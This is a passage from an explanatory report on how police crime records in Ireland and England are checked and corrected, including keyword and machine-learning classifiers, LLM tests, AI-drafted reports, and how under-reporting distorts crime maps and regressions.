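The next crisis began in 2017, when CSO statisticians found errors in police homicide records. Police had marked some killings as non-primary, beneath a less serious offence, and had entered more than one victim in a single record. In some cases they had linked the records of two victims and marked one as non-primary, so that only one death counted. They had also classified some fatal collisions as dangerous driving, although Ireland's homicide figures include deaths caused by dangerous driving. The CSO postponed its releases while the police investigated. The corrections helped to raise the number of homicides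 for 2003 to 2016 by 18%. In March 2018 the CSO resumed publication under a new label, "Statistics Under Reservation".

The CSO's checks also found faults that would mislead a model:

- More crimes had a reporting date of 1 January 2017 than of any other day that year. The CSO suspected that PULSE would not accept a date from before the current year. Forecasting software would learn a New Year surge that might not exist.
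- In 2011 only 54% of the crimes that police had marked as solved had a valid charge or summons attached. By 2020, after a software upgrade tied the two together, practically all did. A model of which cases police can solve would learn very different things from the two periods.

Police then linked their call-handling system to PULSE, so that closing a crime-related call automatically creates a PULSE record. No record is created if somebody cancels the call instead. In 2021 the Garda Commissioner disclosed that staff had wrongly cancelled emergency calls. The police examined about 6,000 serious cases and found 141 that should have led to a crime record. That was too few to affect the national statistics, but many of the cancelled calls concerned domestic violence. The Irish Examiner's *CSO seeks ‘end-to-end review’ of how Gardaí record crimes* reported that the CSO's fourth review kept the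 reservation in place and called for a "full end-to-end review" of recording.

The CSO lifted the reservation in October 2023 for data from the start of that year. Its main reason, given in its *Review of the Quality of Recorded Crime Statistics 2023* (2023), was that the police had set up a formal system for checking PULSE and had begun to publish the results. The CSO also found that 98% of crimes in its own sample were correctly classified. But it has not published a new estimate of missing crimes since the one for 2017, so the evidence that existing records are accurate is stronger than the evidence that PULSE is complete.

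Ireland's police, the Garda Síochána, now publish 13 measures of crime data quality every quarter. One check described in *AGS Crime Incident Data Quality Metrics* (2026) looks for a theft and an assault at about the same time in the same district, which may be a single robbery wrongly recorded as two crimes. Other checks search the written accounts of minor assaults and sudden deaths for words that suggest a more serious crime, or look for records of violence between relatives that lack a domestic abuse marker.

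The police also review samples twice a year. In Garda Síochána's *Review of the Quality of PULSE Crime Data for Q4 2024*, 97.7% of sampled crimes had the right classification and 99% of sampled cases followed the counting rules. Staff had entered 86.6% of crimes by the day after they were reported. All these checks start from records already on PULSE.

### Taking a model or a finding abroad

A developer who takes an American robbery model to England first needs to know whether it was trained on a department's own records or on the national totals. The hierarchy rule applies only to what agencies send to the summary system, so a model trained on a department's own records may have learned from the friend's assault, which the national totals leave out.

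Even with detailed records, the counting rule can change which area appears worse. Suppose one district has 100 robberies a month with one victim each, and another has 90 with an average of 1.3 victims, perhaps because people leave its bars in groups. The first district ranks higher under NIBRS, by 100 to 90, but the second ranks higher when robberies are counted by victim, by 117 to 100. A force that sent its patrols to the top-ranked district would choose a different one under each rule.

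The best remedy is to convert both datasets to the less detailed count before comparing them. An analyst can reduce NIBRS or PULSE records to roughly the English count because both systems keep the extra offences. Expanding English records to match NIBRS or PULSE would mean recovering the missing offences from free text. The developer should then retrain the model on local records. If the model performs badly in an American city, there may be no audit to help the developer judge whether the model or the recording is the cause.

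The same problem affects research findings that depend on how police count crimes. A Scottish study might use the separate dates in the records to find that assaults on the same victim become more frequent over time. In England, police create a single crime record when a victim reports all the attacks in one call, so a researcher repeating the study there could find no escalation in the same violence.

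## Automated tools that classify and check crime records

Officers sometimes leave a coded field blank or choose the wrong code but describe the event accurately in the free text of the crime record. Software that reads the text can correct some of these errors, but only if the police created a record.

### How the national tool finds knife crime

Knife-crime figures used to depend on officers remembering to flag each offence in which somebody used a knife. They often forgot, as Ben Kendall Ward recalls in *The new knife crime methodology*. As a police information analyst, Kendall Ward read the relevant crimes every quarter to find the ones officers had failed to flag. Some forces searched their databases instead, and others relied on the flags alone, so two forces with the same number of stabbings could report different totals.

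In 2020 the Home Office introduced the National Data Quality Improvement Service (NDQIS), which uses software from a company called Datactics. It processes crime records in three steps:

1. A filter selects candidate records. The record must be valid, its offence code must be one that the knife figures cover, such as robbery or assault with injury, and its text must contain a word such as "knife", "stab" or "puncture".
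2. The software compares the text with a dictionary and a set of rules listing words and sentences associated with knife crime.
3. It puts each record in one of three groups. High-confidence records get a flag automatically, low-confidence records go to a person in the force, and rejected records get no flag.

ONS published results for the first 12 forces to use the tool. For every 1,000 candidate records, they work out as follows.

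| Group | Records | Flagged as knife crime | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 660 | 660 | 13 wrongly flagged |
| Low confidence | 210 | 107 | Not measured |
| Rejected | 130 | 0 | 1 missed |
| Total | 1,000 | 767 | |

The error figures come from an audit in which Home Office statisticians agreed with 98% of the high-confidence decisions and 99% of the rejections. The figure of 107 represents the 51% of low-confidence records that people in the police forces read and accepted. If those reviewers were always right, about 98% of the tool's flags are correct and it misses almost no knife crime among the candidate records.

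The audit did not cover records that failed the filter. If an officer describes a wound without using any of the listed words, the filter excludes the record, and ONS gives no estimate of how often this happens. Suppose a force has 10,000 records with relevant offence codes and 1,000 pass the filter. If 1% of the other 9,000 involved a knife, the tool would miss 90 knife crimes, and the share of knife crimes it finds would fall from nearly 100% to 89%. Statisticians would have to read a random sample of the records without keywords to measure how many knife crimes the filter misses.

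In early tests, the first version also wrongly flagged cases because it relied on matching words. In some, people had threatened to harm themselves with a knife, and in others the text mentioned a knife from an earlier offence. Statisticians agreed with 95% of its high-confidence decisions, and with 98% after they rewrote the rules. ONS said the tool used no artificial intelligence and did not learn from the reviewers' decisions. Any change to the rules must be decided by statisticians, tested and announced to users.

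This design gives the same result for the same text in every force. It also saves time, because an analyst who once had to read all 1,000 candidates now reads 210. Those 210 still need a reader because 107 are real knife crimes and 103 are not, so flagging or rejecting them all would misclassify about half.

### What NDQIS did to the knife figures

The tool came with new definitions because the pilot showed that forces disagreed about what counted. Some had included threats such as "I will get a knife and stab you", even though nobody had a knife at the time. Under the new guidance, a knife must be present or the victim must believe that it is. Police chiefs also stopped counting broken bottles, which lowered the figures by about 2%, and started counting tools such as screwdrivers and chisels, which raised the figures by about 2%.

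For the year to March 2020, the 12 forces counted knife crime both ways. The new count was 2% higher overall, with robberies up 4%, assaults up 1% and threats to kill down 8%, though two forces saw relatively large increases. ONS could not separate the effect of the new rule on threats from that of the software, because most forces had previously sent only totals.

ONS used counts from both methods to adjust the figures for earlier years. In its example, a force finds 220 knife assaults with the new method and 200 with the old, so statisticians multiply its older assault figures by 1.10. A quarterly count of 42 assaults becomes 46. ONS calculated separate ratios for robbery and threats to kill but left rarer offences unadjusted.

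This method assumes that officers in each force forgot to add the flag about as often in earlier years as in 2019–20. It also applies one ratio across a whole force, so it cannot correct a map of individual streets. A force that still has the old free text could avoid both problems by running the current rules over it to flag each record again, even if the officers who recorded the crimes have since left.

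NDQIS also makes it harder to manipulate the figures used to judge the government's target of halving knife crime. An officer who leaves off the flag no longer lowers the count if the text still mentions the knife, though leaving the knife out of the text as well would lower it. Coverage is incomplete even among the seven forces in the Home Office's *Police recorded knife-enabled robbery offences methodology note* (2026), which together accounted for 70% of knife robberies in the year to June 2024. Five of them use NDQIS for these figures, while West Midlands, which helped to pilot the tool, and the British Transport Police send manual returns.

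### From knives to domestic abuse

NDQIS is now available to 42 forces, according to ONS, although not all use it for every purpose. It automatically flags offences that involve knives or sharp instruments, domestic abuse, child sexual abuse or an online element. The Home Office expected flagging of online crime to improve most because officers applied that flag so poorly. For hate crime, the tool only suggests records that may be wrongly flagged, and a person decides, because ONS considers the judgement too subjective to automate.

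The published accuracy figures cover only knives. They may not apply to domestic abuse, because a knife is usually named in the text, whereas domestic abuse depends on the relationship between the people involved.

In a 2022 letter to ONS, *Knife-Enabled Crime Statistics for England and Wales*, the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) found that the tool had made knife figures more accurate and consistent. But it noted that the tool was hard for the public to scrutinise because an outside company had built it, and that ONS had said little about its limitations. OSR asked ONS to publish a development plan, but ONS had still not done so by OSR's 2024 review. ONS then promised an updated account of the method by autumn 2025, but in July 2026 it was promising one for later that year. Until ONS publishes that account, anyone training a model on the domestic abuse flag has no published error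 rate to use.

### Checks that never read the text

The Home Office Data Hub checks data each month for problems such as expired codes and implausible totals, but not for whether a record matches what happened. After the burglary rules changed in 2023, the Home Office added checks on how forces were applying them. A burglary that an officer recorded as criminal damage would pass all these checks, because both codes are valid.

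ONS also checks the totals, using a system that highlights large changes from the previous year, such as those of at least 50% and more than 100 crimes. That test would not flag a fall from 400 robberies to 210. Staff also look for breaks in longer trends, but a slow decline in recording could still go unnoticed for years.

The Data Hub also checks for high numbers of cancelled crimes, but these are difficult to interpret. A force may cancel many crimes because it records every report at first contact and investigates afterwards. A force that breaks the rules by keeping reports as incidents until it has investigated may cancel few, and so look better on this check.

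Police forces are making more of their checks with robotic process automation, software that carries out routine clerical steps. The Office for Statistics Regulation found that some forces use it to select crime records for manual review and to check whether officers have applied the right outcome. It can also fill gaps in a record with information from another system. By June 2026 the Home Office had spent £10.1 million helping 27 forces use such software, according to the UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), and the department wants every force to have it by the end of the current Parliament.

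The regulator welcomed these tools but warned that forces might rely on them and stop looking for the causes of errors. If software corrects the same missing field every night, nobody has a reason to fix the form that lets officers skip it. Automatic filling can also make a mistake harder to find. For example, copying the caller's address from the incident log into a crime record with no location completes the record, but it may place a street robbery at the caller's home. A force could mark every field that software has filled so that analysts can exclude those entries from a map.

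### Models that learn from labelled records

NDQIS applies rules that people wrote, whereas a learned classifier finds patterns in records that are already labelled. Cook, Weir and Humphreys tested both approaches on domestic abuse records in *Improving police recorded crime data for domestic violence and abuse* (2025). They tried to recover the relationship between victim and suspect from the officer's notes. Knowing the relationship is useful because the risk factors for repeat abuse differ between partners and other relatives.

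One force supplied 19,013 records from 2020 to 2024, with notes averaging 46 words. The researchers removed records with missing or duplicated text, a blank relationship or a relationship outside the legal definition of domestic abuse. They sorted the remaining 12,486 records into ex-partners (47%), current partners (33%) and other family (20%). They trained the models on 70% of these records and tested them on the rest.

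The simplest method assigned a relationship from keywords such as "ex-boyfriend" and defaulted to "ex-partner" when it found no keywords. When it assigned a relationship, it matched the officer's label 70% of the time on average. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees based on individual words, reached 79%. DistilBERT, a small language model that uses word order and context, reached 83%.

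In the table, precision is the share of cases the model placed in a group that the officer had also placed there. Recall is the share of cases the officer placed in a group that the model also placed there. The last column shows DistilBERT's results when it classified only the 60% of cases in which its confidence score was highest.

| Relationship | Precision | Recall | Precision when answering 60% of cases |
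|---|---|---|---|
| Ex-partner | 85% | 85% | 92% |
| Current partner | 73% | 82% | 91% |
| Other family | 93% | 77% | 96% |

Current partners were hardest to identify because officers wrote phrases such as "her partner had previously assaulted her", which do not show whether the relationship had ended. Leaving such cases unanswered helped most with this group. Out of 1,000 records, DistilBERT would answer 600 and get about 24 to 54 wrong, and a person would read the other 400. In a 2026 article for CREST, a British centre for security research, the researchers put the error rate at close to one in twenty and reported that the model processed 15,000 records in less than three minutes.

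These results may not hold for records in which the relationship field is blank, which are the ones a force would use the model on. The test included only records in which the officer had filled in the field, and an officer too rushed to complete it may also have written a vaguer note. Somebody would have to read a sample of records with the field blank and compare their own answers with the model's to find out.

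The researchers could not test whether accuracy differed between ethnic groups, because most victims with a recorded ethnicity were white and the researchers did not know why ethnicity was missing from the other records. When they tried the same method on fields that hardly varied, its performance dropped to almost zero. Rare offences would present a similar difficulty. If one record in 1,000 concerns a particular offence, a model that never predicts it is still right 99.9% of the time.

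*Improving police recorded crime data with natural language processing*, a summary from VISION, the research group to which two of the authors belong, encourages forces to adopt such tools and suggests that they could help restore confidence in police figures. The tools could make existing records more complete by filling in relationships. But the figures lost their accreditation largely because of doubts about whether police were recording crimes at all, and the tools cannot find unrecorded crimes.

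Missing markers can also hide patterns in the data. *Drunk and disorderly data* (2025) used text analysis to identify crimes involving alcohol. In the most deprived areas, it estimated twice as many of these crimes as the police measure did. It also estimated that alcohol played a part in as large a share of crime in less deprived areas as in the most deprived ones, which the police measure had not shown.

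Los Angeles Times reporters reviewed about a year of Los Angeles police records and found serious assaults that the department had classified as minor. They then trained a classification algorithm on this work and used it to look for similar errors in eight years of records. In 2015 they reported that the department had misclassified an estimated 14,000 serious assaults. The algorithm could detect these errors because it was trained on the reporters' reading of the cases rather than on the department's codes.

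### Tests of large language models

Large language models can follow written instructions, so a force could give one the text of a recording rule instead of thousands of labelled examples. Published tests have mostly covered related tasks and have not measured how well these models choose an offence code under the Counting Rules.

The closest example is *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), a study of race-blind charging, in which prosecutors consider a case without information about race. One of its prompts has a model score, from 0 to 100, how consistent a police narrative is with robbery. The model must first justify its answer in one sentence, and must use only the facts of the incident and ignore any later charging decision.

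A force crime registrar could adapt this method by hiding the offence code, scoring every recorded theft for signs of robbery or burglary, and reading the highest-scoring cases. This search should find cases like Washington's missing television, which police recorded as unlawful entry and theft.

*Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) applied language models with extra training for the task to British police incident logs. It notes that the free text in police systems is often far more detailed than the coded fields beside it. Agreement with human readers can be a misleading measure of a model's success when the thing being counted is rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 logs involve mental ill health. A model that finds all 50 but also wrongly flags 4% of the other 950 would agree with a careful reader on 96% of the logs, but its total would be 88 cases, which is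 76% too many.

Researchers have also tested language models on the narratives police write about road crashes. *Improving Crash Data Quality with Large Language Models* (2025) compared ten models, from large language models to simple statistical classifiers, on crash reports from Kentucky. The researchers used only models that could run on local hardware, because the reports often contained names and licence numbers. Crime reports contain similar personal details, so a police force may face the same constraint.

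*Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (2026) measured how often newer models gave an answer and how often those answers matched the official crash codes. It did not automatically treat the database as correct when the two differed. Tests on crime records need the same caution, since the official code may be wrong.

Offence coding is also harder than classifying a single narrative. When a woman reports that her former partner has waited outside her office again, the correct entry depends on whether and when she has reported him before, and whether the police have dealt with him since. A model cannot apply that rule without the earlier records, however accurately it classifies the text of the new report.

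*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) warns that descriptions of the same crime can vary with the race and gender of the victim and offender, so a model may classify equivalent events differently. The research it cites examined American crime news, so the extent of the problem in British police reports is unknown. The paper also warns that generative models can exaggerate the tone of a text when they summarise it. A force can reduce that risk by running the classifier on the original account rather than a summary.

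### Why past records are poor teachers

A model trained on a force's old offence codes learns how its officers classified crimes, which may differ from how the rules required them to. Suppose a force has 100 reports in which a thief threatened the victim with force but caused no injury. All 100 are robberies, but officers recorded 80 as theft and 20 as robbery, and nothing in the text distinguishes the two groups. A model trained to match the officers' codes would match the most by classifying all 100 as theft.

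| Who classifies the 100 reports | Matches the officers' codes | Correct under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Officers | 100 | 20 |
| Model trained on their codes | 80 | 0 |
| Model that follows the rules | 20 | 100 |

The trained model makes the error in every case, yet it scores four times as well as the correct model when its developers test it against old records, so a police force that chose its software by this score would buy the wrong product.

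If officers had instead recorded 80 of the 100 reports correctly as robbery and, through occasional slips, the other 20 as theft, the trained model would classify all 100 as robbery. Learned classifiers can therefore correct careless recording, but they entrench errors that come from targets, poor training or a shared misunderstanding of the rules. They also continue to apply old rules. A model trained on records from 2018 to 2023 would learn to record stalking and an accompanying assault as two crimes, although the current rules normally require one.

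To detect inherited errors, a force could take a random sample of reports, including incidents that police closed without recording a crime. Specialists would read or listen to each report and apply the current rules without seeing the officer's code or the model's answer. The force would then compare the officers' codes and the model's answers with the specialists' decisions. HMICFRS inspectors already establish the correct answer in a similar way, so forces could use audit samples as a benchmark.

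Reviewing only the cases in which the model and the officers disagree would miss the errors they share. In the robbery example, a reviewer would read 20 reports and find that the officers were right every time. The reviewer would not see the 80 robberies that both called theft.

The results should also be broken down by offence, police station and group of victims, because a good average can hide serious errors in one of them. This is difficult for small groups because the estimates are imprecise. With 50 reports and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way.

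Researchers can also change the race or sex of a person in a narrative and see whether the model changes its answer. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* follows earlier work by the same team that did this with Boston police reports. This test can detect a model that treats otherwise identical accounts differently, but not an officer who wrote a less serious account because of who the victim was.

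### PoliceAI and automated classification

Some British forces are trying software that helps classify crime reports. *Crime and Policing Bill* (Katz, 2026), a minister's letter to members of the House of Lords, describes these systems as semi-automated but gives no accuracy figures. According to the letter, PoliceAI, a national centre for artificial intelligence in policing, will work on making crime recording and classification faster and more accurate.

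The government launched the PoliceAI centre in June 2026 with £75 million over three years. "Crime data integrity tools" are among its priorities for the first year. The centre will test commercial and open-source models and advise forces on using them, but it will not run them for everyday police work. Chief officers will still decide what to use and be accountable for the results.

The UK government's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* promises independent tests for accuracy and bias, and a public registry of the tools that forces use, with a first version due by autumn 2026. The pilots it announces in up to ten forces concern digital evidence, not crime classification. The registry should state what each classification tool's accuracy was measured against, because "90% accurate" could mean agreement with previously recorded codes or with a specialist applying the rules.

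Testing also has to cover how people use the tools. *Don't Let AI Do the Policing* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2025 workshop on evaluating language models for policing, where police chiefs, officials, companies and academics tried out the models. One risk in crime recording is that busy staff accept whatever code the software suggests. A force could measure this by occasionally inserting a wrong suggestion into a training exercise and counting how many people correct it.

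The case for automation is strongest where the rules are clear and there are many records to check. A single version of a program applies the same criteria everywhere and can check every record, which even a well-staffed central unit may be unable to do. The government expects PoliceAI's many tools together to free time equivalent to 3,000 officers, but crime classification could account for little of that if someone still has to check each suggestion.

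Some of the largest gains could come from checking incidents that police never recorded as crimes. HMICFRS checked 2,242 incidents of one type of antisocial behaviour and found 374 unrecorded crimes, so a person reading 100 of those logs at random would find about 17. If software put the logs most likely to contain an unrecorded crime first, the same person could find more with the same effort. The government is also funding tools that transcribe 999 and 101 calls. A force could search the transcripts for crimes that the caller described but the call handler left out of the log, provided that a person checked the results.

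Efforts to save time can also damage the data. In *Police.AI*, a 2026 commentary from the defence and security research institute RUSI, Glantz and Hüsch argue that cuts to paperwork will harm AI tools first if officers record less as a result. A shorter form may save an officer time but leave a classifier with too little text to distinguish a robbery from a theft.

### When software writes the account

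AI-drafted police reports affect the data earlier, because they change the text that the other tools depend on. Draft One, which the American company Axon launched in 2024, turns the audio from an officer's body-worn camera into a draft report that the officer then edits and approves.

Such drafts could make reports more complete, since the audio may preserve details that an officer forgets. But if a robber silently shows a knife and nobody mentions it aloud, the draft will omit it unless the officer adds it, and a keyword tool such as NDQIS will find nothing to flag. A draft that routinely notes "no knife was seen" could also pass the first filter because it contains the word "knife", and the rules or a human reviewer would then have to check it. Either effect could shift the figures when a force adopts the software, even if crime stayed the same.

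Evidence that drafting tools save time is mixed at best. In a randomised trial published in 2024, Ian Adams and colleagues compared 755 reports by 85 patrol officers in an American police department. AI assistance made no significant difference to how long the reports took to write. The trial tested an early version of the technology, and later versions may do better.

AI drafting also weakens the check that exposed downgraded crimes in Los Angeles, which compared offence codes with the written narratives. If one system writes the narrative and suggests the code, the same misunderstanding can appear in both, and a checker will find no mismatch. An auditor would need the original recording or call to find the error.

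Concern about AI-written police reports has led American states to regulate them, according to an article cited in *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026). Since January 2026, California has required police to disclose when AI helped write a report and to keep the AI's first draft, so a reviewer can compare it with the version the officer signed.

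## How reporting and recording errors distort comparisons between places

A crime map can rank areas incorrectly when police records miss a larger share of crimes in some areas than in others. If the share were the same everywhere, the ranking would still be correct.

### Which errors reorder a map

Under-counting does not change how areas rank if the police record the same share of crimes everywhere. Suppose they record 40%. An area with 1,200 crimes would have 480 on record, and its neighbour with 1,000 would have 400. Both recorded totals are far too low, but the first area's is still 20% higher, just as its true total is.

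Random error depends on luck, such as whether a passer-by happened to see the crime and call the police. If each crime has a 40% chance of entering the records, 1,000 crimes will usually produce between 370 and 430 records, while ten crimes on one street could easily produce anything from one to seven. Random error can therefore reverse the ranking of two quiet streets on one month's map. But it does not consistently favour either street, and it matters less as the analyst adds more months.

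More data does not help when the error differs by place. Take two hypothetical areas with the same amount of crime:

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reporting rate | 50% | 35% |
| Crimes reported | 500 | 350 |
| Recording rate | 98.1% | 86.4% |
| Crimes recorded | about 490 | about 302 |

Area A appears to have 62% more crime than Area B, and this will continue every year unless the rates change. Area B would need about 1,620 crimes to match A's recorded total. If B had 1,500 crimes, 50% more than A, it would still rank second on the map.

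The reporting rates in this example are invented. The recording rates are those of Essex and Nottinghamshire, the extremes among whole forces, not among neighbourhoods. A would appear to have 43% more crime than B if only the reporting rates differed, compared with a gap of 14% if only the recording rates differed. Better recording by the police could therefore remove only the smaller part of the distortion.

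Recording can also vary between types of street. In April 2025 the Home Office made clear to forces that a thief who uses or threatens violence in a shop has committed robbery of business property. Recorded business robberies then rose by 91% to 29,669 in the year to March 2026, while robberies of personal property fell by 9%, according to ONS's *Crime in England and Wales* (2026). ONS attributes the rise in total robbery mainly to better recording. Earlier maps therefore probably understated robbery more in shopping streets than in residential ones.

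### Who tells the police

In the year to March 2026, victims said that 36% of the crimes in the Crime Survey's headline count, excluding fraud and computer misuse, were reported to the police. The share is lower than the 42% for the comparable subset because the headline count also includes minor thefts, such as things taken from outside a home, which people evidently report less often.

The average hides much larger differences between offences. *The Impact of Measurement Error in Regression Models* (Pina-Sánchez, Buil-Gil and colleagues, 2023) used the Crime Survey and its American counterpart to calculate the share of crimes known to the police.

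| Offence | England and Wales, 2018–19 | United States, 2017–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle theft | 89.7% | 73.5% |
| Burglary | 59.5% | 45.4% |
| Violent crime | 38.8% | 46.6% |
| Property crime | 36.7% | 41.8% |
| All crimes in the survey | 37.3% | 42.0% |

The two surveys define offences differently, and the American figure for vehicle theft comes from only 33 cases. Differences in reporting rates between offences still matter for any map of total crime. If one district has 100 car thefts and another has 100 violent crimes, then at the English rates the police would hear of about 90 in the first and 39 in the second. The map would show more than twice as much crime in the district with the car thefts.

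Reporting also depends on local policing. ONS attributes part of the recent growth in recorded shoplifting to closer contact between police and retailers, so a town centre with such contact could have more recorded offences than one without it, even if shoplifting is equally common in both.

*The accuracy of crime statistics* (Buil-Gil, Moretti and Langton, 2021) reviews research on who reports crime, much of it American. This research generally finds lower reporting rates in deprived neighbourhoods and in areas with many immigrants than in middle-class areas. Young people report less often than older adults, and men less often than women. People are more willing to cooperate with the police if they consider them fair, and badly handled stop and search may discourage them. The seriousness of the crime also strongly influences whether people report it.

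The English figures in the same paper show smaller and less consistent differences. They come from the 2011/12 Crime Survey and give the share of crimes that the police learned about.

| Victim or area | Violence | Personal theft | Crimes at the home | Vehicle crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 35 | 39% | 35% | 37% | 36% |
| Aged 36 to 55 | 44% | 43% | 41% | 32% |
| Aged 56 and over | 43% | 41% | 40% | 36% |
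| White | 41% | 39% | 39% | 35% |
| Other than white | 39% | 35% | 42% | 34% |
| 30% most deprived areas | 43% | 36% | 40% | 34% |
| 30% least deprived areas | 36% | 40% | 39% | 34% |

The gaps between these groups are all smaller than the 15-point gap between areas A and B. For violence, the gap between deprived and well-off areas is even the reverse of what the wider research would suggest. One possible reason is that police also learn about crimes from sources other than victims. People other than the victim reported about a third of the crimes police knew about, and officers witnessed or discovered another 4.5%. National averages for broad groups can also hide large differences between individual neighbourhoods.

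Deprivation alone is a poor guide to where crime is most under-reported. Buil-Gil, Medina Ariza and Shlomo (2021), in *Measuring the dark figure of crime in geographic areas*, estimated that more crime was unknown to the police in small, deprived cities, but also in wealthy municipalities. Among neighbourhoods, the amount was larger in suburbs with many immigrants, people without qualifications and members of non-Asian minorities. An analyst who raised only the figures for deprived areas would miss the wealthy places and might make comparisons of violence less accurate.

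### A simulated Manchester

Nobody knows how many crimes really happen in a neighbourhood, so nobody can directly measure the error in its police figures. Buil-Gil and colleagues instead built an artificial Manchester in which they knew about every crime:

1. They created 503,127 imaginary residents who matched the 2011 census for each of the city's 1,530 output areas, the smallest areas for which census data are openly published. The characteristics they matched included age, sex, ethnicity, income and education.
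2. They used the 2011/12 Crime Survey to estimate how the number of crimes a person suffers depends on these characteristics and on local deprivation. They then assigned crimes to the residents accordingly.
3. From 14,758 crimes in the survey, they estimated how likely the police were to learn of a crime against each kind of victim. They used these probabilities to mark each simulated crime as known or unknown.

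They kept the 452,604 crimes that happened within 15 minutes' walk of the victim's home and counted them in areas of four sizes. At every size, the police knew about 37.8% of crimes on average, but this percentage varied much more between small areas than between large ones. The table gives the standard deviation, which indicates how far areas typically are from the average.

| Type of area | Number | Lowest and highest share known to police | Standard deviation (points) | Expected from chance alone (points) |
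|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output area (about 125 households) | 1,530 | 25.9% to 51.3% | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Lower layer area (about 1,500 people) | 282 | 34.1% to 42.8% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Middle layer area (about 7,200 people) | 57 | 35.4% to 39.3% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Ward (about 16,000 people) | 32 | 36.5% to 38.7% | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The police could therefore know about twice as many crimes in one output area as in another with the same amount of crime. Personal theft varied most, from an output area where the police knew about every theft to one where they knew about none.

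The paper attributes the greater spread in small areas to their residents being more alike. People who are reluctant to call the police may make up most of one street, whereas a ward mixes them with people who call readily. This is plausible, but it explains only a small part of the simulated result. The last column of the table gives the spread if every crime had the same 37.8% chance of reaching the police. An output area had 296 crimes on average, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of

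> √(0.378 × 0.622 ÷ 296) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

out of the 3.3 in the simulation. For personal theft, with only about 16 crimes per output area, chance could account for practically all of the spread. Most of the error in the smallest areas is therefore random, and an analyst could reduce it by combining several years of data as well as by using larger areas.

The simulation probably understates the lasting differences between places. It assumes that national patterns apply in Manchester, and nationally, deprivation had almost no effect on whether the police knew about a crime. It includes no measure of trust in the police and doesn't account for police failing to record crimes they know about. It also omits crimes against visitors, which matters most in the city centre. The rankings of lower layer areas by simulated crimes known to police matched those from Greater Manchester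 Police's own figures only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation for vehicle crime was 0.12.

Even a twofold difference in reporting is too small to create the most extreme hotspots. In one early study of crime concentration, half of all calls to the police in Boston came from 2.6% of addresses. Those addresses averaged about 37 times as many calls each as the others. But a twofold difference in reporting could easily reverse the ranking of two ordinary streets with eight and six burglaries.

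Those middle rankings matter when a force has enough officers for only some streets. Zeng, Moretti and Buil-Gil (2021) warn that if police in Greater Manchester target places where residents report more crime, they may disadvantage areas where residents under-report it. CREST's *bad data worse predictions* cites a 2021 paper in which Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova examined how such differences in reporting affect predictive systems.

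### What the errors do to a regression

Analysts also use crime records in regressions, which estimate how one quantity changes with another, such as how much burglary rises with unemployment. The effect of missing crimes on the answer depends on how the error enters the data. If X is the true crime rate and X* the recorded one, there are two simple possibilities:

> additive error: X* = X + U
>
> multiplicative error: X* = X × U

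With additive error, U is an amount that does not depend on the level of crime. With multiplicative error, U is the share of crimes that police record, which is the reporting rate times the recording rate in the counting identity. Areas with more crime therefore have more missing crimes. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues tested both versions by comparing police figures with the Crime Survey for property crime in 42 forces, and with death records for homicide in 48 American states. The multiplicative version fitted better in both cases. On average, police records contained 34.7% of the property crimes and 89.3% of the homicides.

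Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

> log X* = log X + log U

If U is 0.4 everywhere, every area's figure moves down by the same amount on the log scale, so the differences between areas on that scale stay correct.

Suppose each extra percentage point of unemployment adds ten crimes per 1,000 residents. If the police record 40% of crimes, only four of the ten appear in the data, so a regression of recorded crime on unemployment finds an effect that is 60% too small. Using the logarithm of recorded crime removes this bias because the regression then estimates percentage changes. If unemployment raises crime by 10%, it also raises recorded crime by 10%. Random variation in the share of crimes recorded makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

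When crime is the predictor, under-counting instead inflates its estimated effect. Suppose each extra crime per 1,000 residents raises an area's score for fear of crime by one point, and police records include only four in ten crimes. Ten extra crimes per 1,000 residents then raise the score by ten points but add only four to the recorded rate, so the regression attributes 2.5 points to each recorded crime. In general, the estimate equals the true effect divided by the share of crimes recorded.

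Random error in a predictor pulls the estimated effect towards zero. In the simplest case, with additive error, the regression multiplies the true effect by

> variance of X ÷ (variance of X + variance of U)

so if noise makes up a fifth of the variation in the recorded rates, the estimate is a fifth too small. Under-counting and random error can partly cancel out. With a recorded share of about 40%, Pina-Sánchez and colleagues expect studies that compare police force areas to overestimate the effect of crime by as much as 100%, whereas uniform under-counting alone would give 150%. With logarithms, they expect an underestimate of around 20%.

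| Role of recorded crime | Scale | If police record 40% everywhere | If the share also varies at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Original | Effect 60% too small | Less precise |
| Outcome | Logarithm | No bias | Less precise |
| Predictor | Original | Effect 2.5 times too large | Pulled towards zero |
| Predictor | Logarithm | No bias | Pulled towards zero |

When crime is a predictor in a regression, errors in the crime figures also affect the estimates for the other variables. The researchers modelled worry about crime using property crime and residents' perceptions of disorder, then added realistic errors to the crime figures alone. The estimated effect of disorder rose by at least 10%, because disorder and crime tend to occur in the same places and the estimate for disorder then included some of the effect of crime.

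Logarithms do not help if the share of crimes recorded depends on the variable under study. Suppose each step up a scale of neighbourhood trust cuts crime by 10% but also raises the share recorded by 10%. Recorded crime then changes by a factor of 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. A researcher would estimate that trust reduces crime by only 1%, because better reporting hides most of the real fall.

Taking logarithms also does not correct for police activity or over-recording, because these add to the recorded count instead of multiplying it. The multiplicative model is therefore unsuitable for offences such as drug possession. Areas with no recorded crimes are also a problem, because zero has no logarithm. Poisson and negative binomial models, which are designed for counts, can include these areas and still estimate percentage effects.

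Researchers do not always take these precautions. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues reviewed 100 articles from a leading criminology journal. Forty used recorded crime as an outcome, and nine of those neither log-transformed it nor used a count model. Sixteen used it as a predictor, and 13 of those left it on its original scale.

### Correcting counts with the Crime Survey

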